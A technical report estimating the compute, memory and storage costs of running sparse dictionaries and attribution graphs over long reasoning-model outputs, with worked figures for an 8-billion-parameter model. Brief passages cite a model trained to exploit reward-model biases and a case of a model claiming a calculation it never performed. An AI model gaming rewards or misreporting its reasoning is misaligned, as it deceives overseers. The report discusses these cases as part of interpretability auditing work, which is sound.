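# The cost of running sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs over long model outputs

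## What the tools do and what an analyst wants from a long output

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. For language models, two of its main tools are the sparse dictionary and the attribution graph. A sparse dictionary is a trained network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally each feature matches one concept a person can describe, such as "Texas". An attribution graph maps how the active features affect each other and the token the model produces next.

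Researchers developed both tools on short prompts, often a single sentence. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produce far more text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a study of this reasoning, allowed up to 16,384 tokens per run on models such as Qwen3-14B. In this report, an output is all the text a model generates in one run, including its reasoning. Analyzing a long output takes more computing, storage and human time than analyzing a one-sentence prompt.

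### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. At each position in a text it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A sampling program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, and the length of the list is the model's width. Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, and adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP works within one position,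 passing the residual stream through a large set of neurons and adding the result back. The values all these parts take on a particular text are the model's activations.

Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual account is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Sparse dictionaries are meant to separate these concepts.

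### Sparse dictionaries

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building attribution graphs, write a sparse dictionary as two equations:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ holds the $d$ activations at one place in the model for one token. The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$ with its bias, turns them into $n$ feature values, where $n$ is often 32 times $d$ or more. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, and some versions remove positive values too. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and Top-k keeps only the $k$ largest values. The result, $\mathbf{z}$, is a long list of almost entirely zeros. The decoder multiplies each non-zero value by that feature's own direction and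 sums the results to approximate some set of activations $\mathbf{h}'$. The training loss penalises approximation error and, unless $f$ already limits the number of non-zero values, feature activity.

The L0 is the number of non-zero features at one token. It can refer to one layer or to the sum over all layers, which is dozens of times larger in a model with dozens of layers. A person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the passages in a large body of text where the feature is most active.

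The choice of $\mathbf{h}'$ determines the kind of dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the same activations it reads, so $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}$. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a wider, sparsely activating version of the layer it approximates. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in an overview of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia, say that SAEs decompose representations and transcoders decompose computations. SAE features show what information is present at a token. To show how the model got from one piece of information to the next, an analyst needs links between features, which transcoders make much easier to compute.

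A per-layer transcoder writes to the one MLP it replaces. A cross-layer transcoder has features that write to their own layer and to every later one. In the formulation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the main paper on attribution graphs, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

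where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature values at layer $\ell'$. The extra decoders cost memory and training time, and they buy shorter explanations. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same concept up to the next, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to read, though it may also hide steps that the real model takes.

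### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers one text and, normally, one next-token prediction. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace each MLP with the transcoder's features. Even with their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, this substitution preserved the original model's most likely next token on only about half of a test set that excluded easy cases. They therefore add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct on the text under study. They also freeze the attention patterns and the model's normalisation factors at their values on that text. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of any feature on any later one becomes linear.

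The graph has four types of node:

- active features, each at a particular layer and token position
- the embeddings of the input tokens
- error nodes, which are the unreconstructed parts of the MLP outputs
- output nodes, which are the logits of the likeliest next tokens

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$, the node whose causes are being computed, has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, \mathbf{e}_t$$

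where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The second expression is the form for per-layer transcoders, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses. It combines the source's decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_s$, the target's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_t$, and a matrix of derivatives $J$ that links the residual stream at the two places while everything nonlinear stays frozen. For a cross-layer transcoder the weight is a sum of such terms, one for each layer the source writes to before the target. One backward pass through the model, starting from the target, yields the edges from all of its sources at once.

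Because the effects are linear, they add up. Apart from constant bias terms, the input to a target feature before its activation function is

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

so a source with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 of whatever total the target receives. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. An explanation that leads back to an error node stops there.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, and pruning cuts it down to the nodes and edges that matter for the chosen output. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

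$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine nodes in ten, which reduced the amount of behaviour the graph explained by about 20%. Analysts then group nodes with similar roles into supernodes, mostly by hand.

With attention frozen, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why attention picked that token. This omission matters more as texts get longer. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention found the name by matching the "Aunt" before it.

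### The Dallas example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted a group the researchers labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" promoted a "say a capital" group, which also promoted "say Austin". The shortcut consisted of direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

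A graph built on a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

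Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The swap lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.44 to 0.09 and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 0.30. To get this result, the researchers had to intervene strongly, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The result is good evidence that the intermediate step can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how much of the ordinary computation goes through that step.

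The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why length changes the problem

The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, and its graph explains one prediction. An output of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 predictions, and a graph for a late one has to include features from all the text before it, so later graphs are also larger. Published work mostly covers much shorter text. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph. Reading the graphs is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words.

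The predictions in a long output depend on each other, because every token the model generates becomes input for all later ones. This dependence is perhaps a greater difficulty than the number of predictions. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip at token 2,000 and states a wrong answer at token 9,000. A graph for the answer may lead back to the digits of the slip, but those digits are fixed inputs in that graph, like the user's question. Explaining the slip takes another graph that targets those digits.

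Simpler attribution methods, which score tokens without using features, have the same problem. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that relating each generated token directly to the prompt ignores how generated tokens influence one another. Their graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the feature graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. *Efficient and Faithful Multi-Token Attribution for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related failure, in which attribution concentrates on the model's own reasoning and never reaches the parts of the question that mattered.

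### Four questions about a long output

How much of this an analyst has to face depends on what the analyst wants to know.

To see which concepts appear in an output and when, an analyst needs a dictionary but no graph. The dictionary gives a timeline of feature activity, either by token or by span (a run of consecutive tokens, such as a sentence). A timeline by span requires pooling, which replaces a feature's values at all tokens of the span with one value, such as their maximum or mean. The analyst could then check, for example, whether features for doubt become active before the model abandons an approach. The main hazard is that a concept rarely corresponds to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a timeline of one "during" feature would have missed some of them.

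An analyst may want to know which earlier passage led to a later one. The natural units for this question are sentences or reasoning steps, and the answer is a table of influences between them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by having the model continue 100 times from that sentence or from one with a different meaning, and comparing the final answers. Planning and backtracking sentences tended to matter most. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores how far the probability of each step depends on each earlier step. Neither method needs features, so an analysis that uses more compute to include them should add something about what passed between the two sentences.

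Attribution graphs were made to explain how a model produced a given token, and the model's written reasoning is no substitute for that explanation. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of any such calculation inside the model. On a long output, the analyst must first decide which tokens to graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the method to selected reasoning tokens to get a compact graph for each sentence.

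An auditor may want to know whether anything rare or unexpected happened anywhere in an output. The auditor cannot say beforehand which feature or token to look at, so finding nothing means little unless the search covered the whole output. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short prompts in a set when they were formatted as a dialogue, whatever their subject, but on only one of them without that format. Nothing in the prompts would have led a reader to look for this feature.

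An event confined to one token in 10,000 is much easier to miss than that feature, which was active everywhere. Dictionaries may also be least reliable on the strangest text. For a malware request disguised by scrambled spelling, Ameisen and colleagues found almost nothing but error nodes over the scrambled words.

### A worked example

The computing resources needed depend on the sizes involved, so the values below are for one illustrative case, chosen to resemble a model and dictionary that a small research group could run.

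| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the output | 10,000 tokens |
| Sentences | 500, of 20 tokens each |
| Model size | about 8 billion parameters |
| Layers | 36 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Dictionary | per-layer, 131,072 features in each layer |
| Active features per token, one layer | 64 |
| Active features per token, summed over layers | 2,304 |
| Active features in the whole output, summed over layers | 23,040,000 |

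The model is close to Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen team's configuration file lists 36 layers and a width of 4,096, and the model card for the base version lists 8.2 billion parameters. The dictionary has 32 features for every entry in the residual stream. This size is realistic, since Neuronpedia hosts a transcoder for the smaller Qwen3-4B with 163,840 features in a single layer, and Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Keeping the number of active features constant at 64 is a simplification, because with most activation functions it varies from token to token.

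Only one feature in 2,048 is active at a given token and layer. Even so, the active features of fewer than four tokens would use up the 8,192 feature nodes that *CodeCircuit* allows for a whole graph.

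## The cost of encoding and storing features for every token

The encoder has to compute all 131,072 feature values in a layer to find the 64 that are active. Listing the features of a long output therefore takes more arithmetic than running the model did, even though the finished list is small.

### Encoding

The encoder multiplies the $d$ activations at a token by a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Every entry of the matrix costs one multiplication and one addition, so one token in one layer needs

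$$C_{\text{enc}} = 2dn = 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07 \times 10^{9}$$

operations, and all 36 layers need $3.9 \times 10^{10}$. A forward pass through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, or $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ per token for 8.2 billion parameters. Encoding is thus about 2.4 times as expensive as running the model. That rule of thumb leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. Counting them lowers the ratio to about 2 on an output of 10,000 tokens.

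Encoding the whole output takes $3.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Ameisen and colleagues base their compute estimates on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, running at half its peak speed, or about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At that rate, the encoding takes 0.8 seconds and the model's forward pass takes 0.4 seconds.

Loading the dictionary can easily take longer than encoding. Its encoders and decoders hold $3.9 \times 10^{10}$ numbers, or 77 GB at two bytes each. The model's weights add 16 GB, so the two don't fit together in the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100. An analyst who only wants to know which features are active can leave the decoders on disk and load just the encoders, which take 39 GB. At 5 GB per second, loading them still takes 8 seconds, ten times as long as the encoding, so it saves time to load the dictionary once and run many outputs through it.

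These times are for a finished output, where the GPU can process all 10,000 positions together. Encoding each token as the model generates it is slower, because the GPU has to read all 39 GB of encoder weights from its memory for every new token. At 3 TB per second, this takes 13 milliseconds per token, or about two minutes for the whole output. A server that generates many outputs at once can use each read for all of them.

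A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features has the same encoders, so computing its active features takes the same amount of compute. But it needs a decoder for every pair of layers it connects, so a 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices instead of 36, and the weights grow from 77 GB to about 750 GB.

### Sparse kernels

The analyst needs the decoders to measure how much the dictionary missed, to compute error nodes, or to intervene on features. Adding a dense decoder pass would double the computation used for encoding. A sparse kernel is a GPU routine that fetches and adds up only the decoder vectors of the active features, which takes 1/2,048 as many operations as the dense pass.

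The saving in time is much smaller than that. GPUs are very efficient at multiplying full matrices, and a sparse kernel spends most of its time fetching vectors from memory. In the Neuronpedia overview, Lindsey and colleagues published timings for 1,048,576 tokens with 128 active features each, out of 524,288, and a width of 2,048:

| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, COO format | 8.35 s | not listed |
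| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 s | not listed |
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

COO and CSR are two formats for the same sparse matrix, so a poor choice of format alone can make decoding almost ten times slower. The OpenAI and Meta kernels ran at about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so their running time is easy to predict from the number of decoder vectors and the length of each. The example output has 23 million active features with vectors of length 4,096, about a third of the data in the benchmark, so decoding it should take around 0.3 seconds on the same hardware. Storing the numbers in bfloat16, a two-byte format, halves the time compared with four-byte numbers.

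Dense multiplication can still be faster than sparse decoding if the dictionary is small or many features are active. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) timed PyTorch's embedding_bag routine against dense decoding in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. Sparse decoding was faster below roughly 100 active features per token for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, below about 50 at 16 times, and below about 20 at 8 times. The example dictionary, with 64 active features at 32 times the width, is within the range where sparse decoding is faster, but not far below the threshold. A faster sparse kernel would presumably raise these thresholds.

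Sparsity saves less compute for someone who already has a trained dictionary than the literature might suggest. Ameisen and colleagues note that the decoder's forward and backward passes and the encoder's backward pass are the ones that involve only active features. The encoder's forward pass remains dense, and it accounts for nearly all the compute when the dictionary is not being trained.

### Which layers to encode

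Compute and storage are both proportional to the number of layers encoded, so the simplest way to reduce them is to encode fewer layers. Researchers who train dictionaries for publication also have to choose which layers to cover. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, covers all layers of the 2B and 9B models but only some layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, but provides its widest SAEs, with about a million features, only at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

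In the example, those depths correspond roughly to layers 9, 18, 23 and 31. Encoding only these layers cuts everything to a ninth, including the dictionary weights, which shrink to under 9 GB. This is often good enough for a timeline of concepts, since the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next. It works less well for an attribution graph, because the entire output of any MLP without a transcoder becomes an error node. An auditor looking for something unknown also has a reason to encode every layer, since the four layers alone would miss a feature that is visible only at layer 27.

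### Storage

The size of the stored result depends almost entirely on whether it includes the zeros. With two bytes per number, the raw activations of the residual stream, one vector per token and layer, take

$$10{,}000 \times 36 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.9 \text{ GB}$$

Writing out all 131,072 feature values in place of each vector takes 32 times as much, 94 GB. Keeping only the active features, each as a four-byte index and a two-byte value, takes

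$$23{,}040{,}000 \times 6 \text{ bytes} \approx 138 \text{ MB}$$

Tighter packing could reduce this to about 95 MB, because an index into 131,072 features needs only 17 bits. If the number of features varies from token to token, the file also has to include where each token's features begin, which adds a megabyte or two.

The next table scales these figures up. The times are for one H100 at the rate above, and the dictionary weights stay at 77 GB throughout.

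| | One output | 1,000 outputs | 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forward pass | 0.4 s | 6 minutes | 107 hours |
| Encoding, all layers | 0.8 s | 13 minutes | 215 hours |
| Token IDs | 40 kB | 40 MB | 40 GB |
| Active features | 138 MB | 138 GB | 138 TB |
| Raw activations | 2.9 GB | 2.9 TB | 2.9 PB |
| All feature values, with zeros | 94 GB | 94 TB | 94 PB |

Storage is not a problem for a single output, because the dictionary is more than 500 times the size of the features it produces. After about 560 outputs, the features take up more space than the dictionary. At a million outputs they fill a large storage system, though pooling them over sentences would reduce their size. Saving the edges between features as well would fill the same system after far fewer outputs.

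The data worth keeping depends on what the analyst might want to do later. Active features are enough for timelines and searches, but they don't include the reconstruction errors and can't be used to try a different dictionary. The errors are full-length vectors, so storing them takes as much space as storing raw activations. With raw activations, the analyst can recompute the errors and try other dictionaries, but the residual stream alone takes 21 times as much space as the active features. Recomputing a transcoder's errors also requires the MLP outputs, which doubles the space needed for raw activations.

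Draye and colleagues store training activations as 8-bit integers and compress the result, which reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Errors of that size may average out over hundreds of millions of training tokens. In the analysis of a single output, however, they add to the dictionary's own error, so storing each value in two bytes seems safer.

The third option is to store only the token IDs and recompute the features when someone needs them. Recomputing the features of one output takes about a second of GPU time once the model and dictionary are loaded, and recomputing them for all one million outputs takes around 320 GPU-hours. This is the sensible default for most projects. It fails when the same search has to run over the whole collection every day, or when the analyst loses access to the model.

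Recomputed features match the originals only if the model runs on the same tokens, with the same weights in the same number format. The record needs the token IDs because converting text back into tokens can split it differently from the way the model generated it. It also needs the system prompt and the special markers of the chat format, which many logs omit. An 8-bit copy of a model can't replace the 16-bit original because its activations are different. The sampling temperature and random seed don't matter, since the tokens are already fixed.

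Small differences remain even then. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which can change with the GPU, the batch size and whether the model processes the tokens together or one at a time. A feature just above its threshold can disappear, or the 64th and 65th strongest can swap ranks. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, are more sensitive to this because a rounding difference can send a token to a different block. Saving the features of 100 scattered tokens during the first run takes 1.4 MB, and comparing them with the same tokens' features from a later run shows how much the two runs differ.

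### What it costs to train a dictionary

All of the above assumes that the dictionary has already been trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 210 H100-hours. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations and 3,844 H100-hours. The smaller training run would take about as much compute as encoding a million outputs in the example.

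A standard rule for dense training, six operations per parameter per token, reproduces both estimates to within about 6%. For the example dictionary and a billion tokens, it gives $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 130 H100-hours. A cross-layer version with the same number of features would need about 1,250 H100-hours. Comparing the two at equal feature counts overstates the cross-layer version's disadvantage, because Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders reach a given quality with far fewer features and do at least as well for the same money. Sparse kernels also help cross-layer transcoders more, because most of their weights are in the decoders.

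Training can take much longer than the calculated time. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, while the six-operations rule gives about 20. Communication between GPUs and reading activations from disk may account for some of the gap. A realistic budget for a new dictionary is probably several times the theoretical figure.

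Storage can be the harder limit. Lindsey and colleagues put the activations of Llama-1B on a billion tokens at more than 130 TB, which matches storing the input and output of each of the 16 MLPs as two-byte numbers. The same calculation for the example model gives 590 TB. Draye and colleagues report that compression reduced the cache for their 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

One reason to store activations is to shuffle them, so that a training batch doesn't consist of neighbouring tokens from the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling was significantly worse, while Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but had minimal impact on the final result. They recommend a rolling buffer of a million tokens or more as a compromise, and they describe a library from the research group EleutherAI that computes activations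 as needed instead of storing them. According to Draye and colleagues, storage is worthwhile when several training runs use the same activations.

Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute for the first Gemma Scope as for training Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They initialized them from trained single-layer dictionaries and used sparse kernels, which made computation grow in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to spread the decoders over many devices.

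### Does the dictionary fit long reasoning text?

Most analysts will download a dictionary, so the training cost concerns them only if that dictionary doesn't suit their text. It may be a poor fit if it was trained only on short contexts, or on a base model, the version of a model before it is trained to chat or reason.

The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

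where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the vector the dictionary should produce at token $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is what it does produce, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average vector. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. McDougall and colleagues report this for Gemma Scope 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, together with the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Their sequences are about as long as the first tenth of the example output, so the published scores say little about token 9,000.

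Moving from a base model to a chat model looks like the smaller problem. McDougall and colleagues made their chat dictionaries by briefly training the base dictionaries further on the chat models' responses. They cite earlier DeepMind work that found this seldom requires replacing many features. But a model that has learned to write pages of reasoning may have moved further from its base model than an ordinary chat model has.

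Unfamiliar text is a more definite concern. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) shows that SAE reconstructions are better for common word sequences than for rare ones. It also suggests that in later layers, some frequent inputs reflect information from far back in the text and are more likely to occur in long sequences. If so, short training texts would contain few of them. A long derivation full of symbols the model introduced could contain both rare word sequences and long-range inputs that were rare in the dictionary's training data.

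The losses can be large even on ordinary text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a case in which running a model on reconstructed activations made it perform like a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The problem is smaller for an analyst reading features off a finished output, because the encoder always reads the original activations and errors don't build up from token to token, but the timeline still omits whatever the dictionary misses.

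Decoding the example output takes a fraction of a second, and comparing FVU across ten windows of 1,000 tokens shows whether the fit gets worse towards the end. A rise in FVU could come from the position or from the content, since the end of a proof contains different text from the beginning. To separate the two, the analyst can rerun a late passage with only the preceding 500 tokens as context and compare FVU on the same words. If FVU falls a lot, the long context is the likely cause.

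Several groups have trained SAEs on reasoning text, none of them at quite this length or scale:

- *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used a dataset of reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 to train an SAE with 65,536 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The text came from a different model than the one under study.
- *Resa* (2025) worked on one layer of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and includes a ready-made SAE that received further training on reasoning data and another trained on such data from scratch.
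- *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs at six depths on 430,122 sentence averages. These came from 12,102 prompts, or about 36 sentences per prompt, against 500 in the example.

Adapting an existing dictionary takes relatively little compute. Continuing to train the example dictionary on 100 million tokens, or 10,000 outputs, would take 13 H100-hours by the six-operations rule and perhaps 90 at the efficiency of the CLT-Forge run. Averaging the activations before training reduces the compute further. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trained an SAE with 32,768 features on 1.58 million averages in about an hour and a half on four H100s. A per-token SAE would have had to process 266 million tokens from the same data. The averages lose detail about individual tokens, so such an SAE can't replace a transcoder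 in an attribution graph.

A better fit doesn't guarantee that the features mean what their labels suggest. Researchers often identify "reasoning features" by their activity on reasoning text or on words typical of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that such a feature may be responding to the wording rather than the reasoning. A feature that is active on every "wait" would look like one that detects doubt, and more training on text full of "wait" will not fix that.

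### Using the model's own neurons

A model's neurons can be used as features without training a dictionary or encoding each token, and they have no reconstruction error. In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons' mixing of unrelated concepts, the usual objection to using them, is much less of a problem than the field had assumed.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons and SAE features on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after phrases like "The parents". The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed.

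Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinearity, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed most of the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment and found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as the one from city to state.

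The interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case in October and November. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but cautions that the number depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

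In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They still usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

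For a long output, the drawback of using neurons is their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Qwen3 family, the count rises from about 31,000 per token in the 0.6B model to 187,000 in the 14B model. Even the 0.6B model's count is about 13 times the example dictionary's 2,304 active features per token.

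This comparison somewhat favors features, because a dictionary with so few of them would not keep the loss that low without its error terms. Neurons still take much more storage. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer, and saving all of them for 10,000 tokens takes 8.8 GB, against 138 MB for the active features. Index-value pairs save space only if the analyst keeps fewer than a third of the neurons, and the Qwen3 models probably need about that many. Saving the token IDs and recomputing the neurons would be better.

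Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons to explain a model's choice between "is" and "are", which depends on little of what the model is doing. Keeping every prediction intact takes far more, which is why inneratom-ai needed tens of thousands. Neurons therefore look most attractive for explaining one chosen token, and least attractive as a complete record of an output.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, attribution graphs could use neurons instead of transcoders, but a timeline based on the residual stream would still need an SAE.

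The results may also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes repeating the tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Testing reasoning outputs of 10,000 tokens would also be useful.

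## How the cost of an attribution graph grows with length

Finding the 23 million active features in the example output takes about a second of GPU time. Connecting them takes far longer, because the number of possible edges depends on the number of feature pairs. Each active feature can receive an edge from every active feature in an earlier layer at the same or an earlier token.

### One backward pass per target

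To build a graph, a program first runs the model on the finished text. It records the attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs, and encodes the features. Then it goes through the targets and repeats four steps for each:

1. Place the target's encoder vector in the residual stream at the target's layer and token.
2. Run a backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, from there to the start of the model. This yields a vector for every earlier layer and token, which shows how a small change to the residual stream at that place would change the target's input.
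3. For each source, take the dot product of the vector at its place with the source's decoder vector, and multiply by the source's activation. The result is the edge.
4. Store all the edges into the target as one row of a matrix.

In step 2 the program treats the attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs as constants. If it let derivatives flow through the MLPs, the result would mix direct effects with effects that pass through other features. For embeddings and error nodes, the program uses their own vectors in place of a decoder vector. For an output node, the pass starts from the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit.

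A single backward pass gives every edge into its target, and there can be millions. Hanna and colleagues explain that earlier methods switched off one feature at a time and reran the model, so $n$ features took on the order of $n$ forward passes. Gradient-based shortcuts were faster but gave lower-quality estimates. The backward passes give exact edges if the attention patterns and normalisation factors are treated as frozen.

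Building an attribution graph takes a backward pass for every target, and nearly every node is a target. Ameisen and colleagues say that the compute required is linear in the number of active features, and that the backward passes account for most of it. This holds for a given prompt, but a longer prompt has more active features and each pass has more text to cover.

### The growth in computation and edges

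Suppose the text has $T$ tokens, with $k$ active features per token summed over layers. The graph then has about $N = kT$ feature nodes and needs about $kT$ passes. The work in a pass over the whole text has two parts:

$$C_{\text{pass}} \approx \alpha T + \beta T^2$$

The first part is multiplication by the model's weights, which takes the same effort at every token. The second is attention's mixing of information between tokens, which takes some effort for every pair of tokens. Multiplying by the number of passes gives

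$$C_{\text{graph}} \approx k\alpha T^2 + k\beta T^3$$

Doubling the length of the text therefore makes the first part four times as large and the second eight times as large. Many passes are shorter because they start partway through the text or the layers, which lowers the total but doesn't change how fast it grows.

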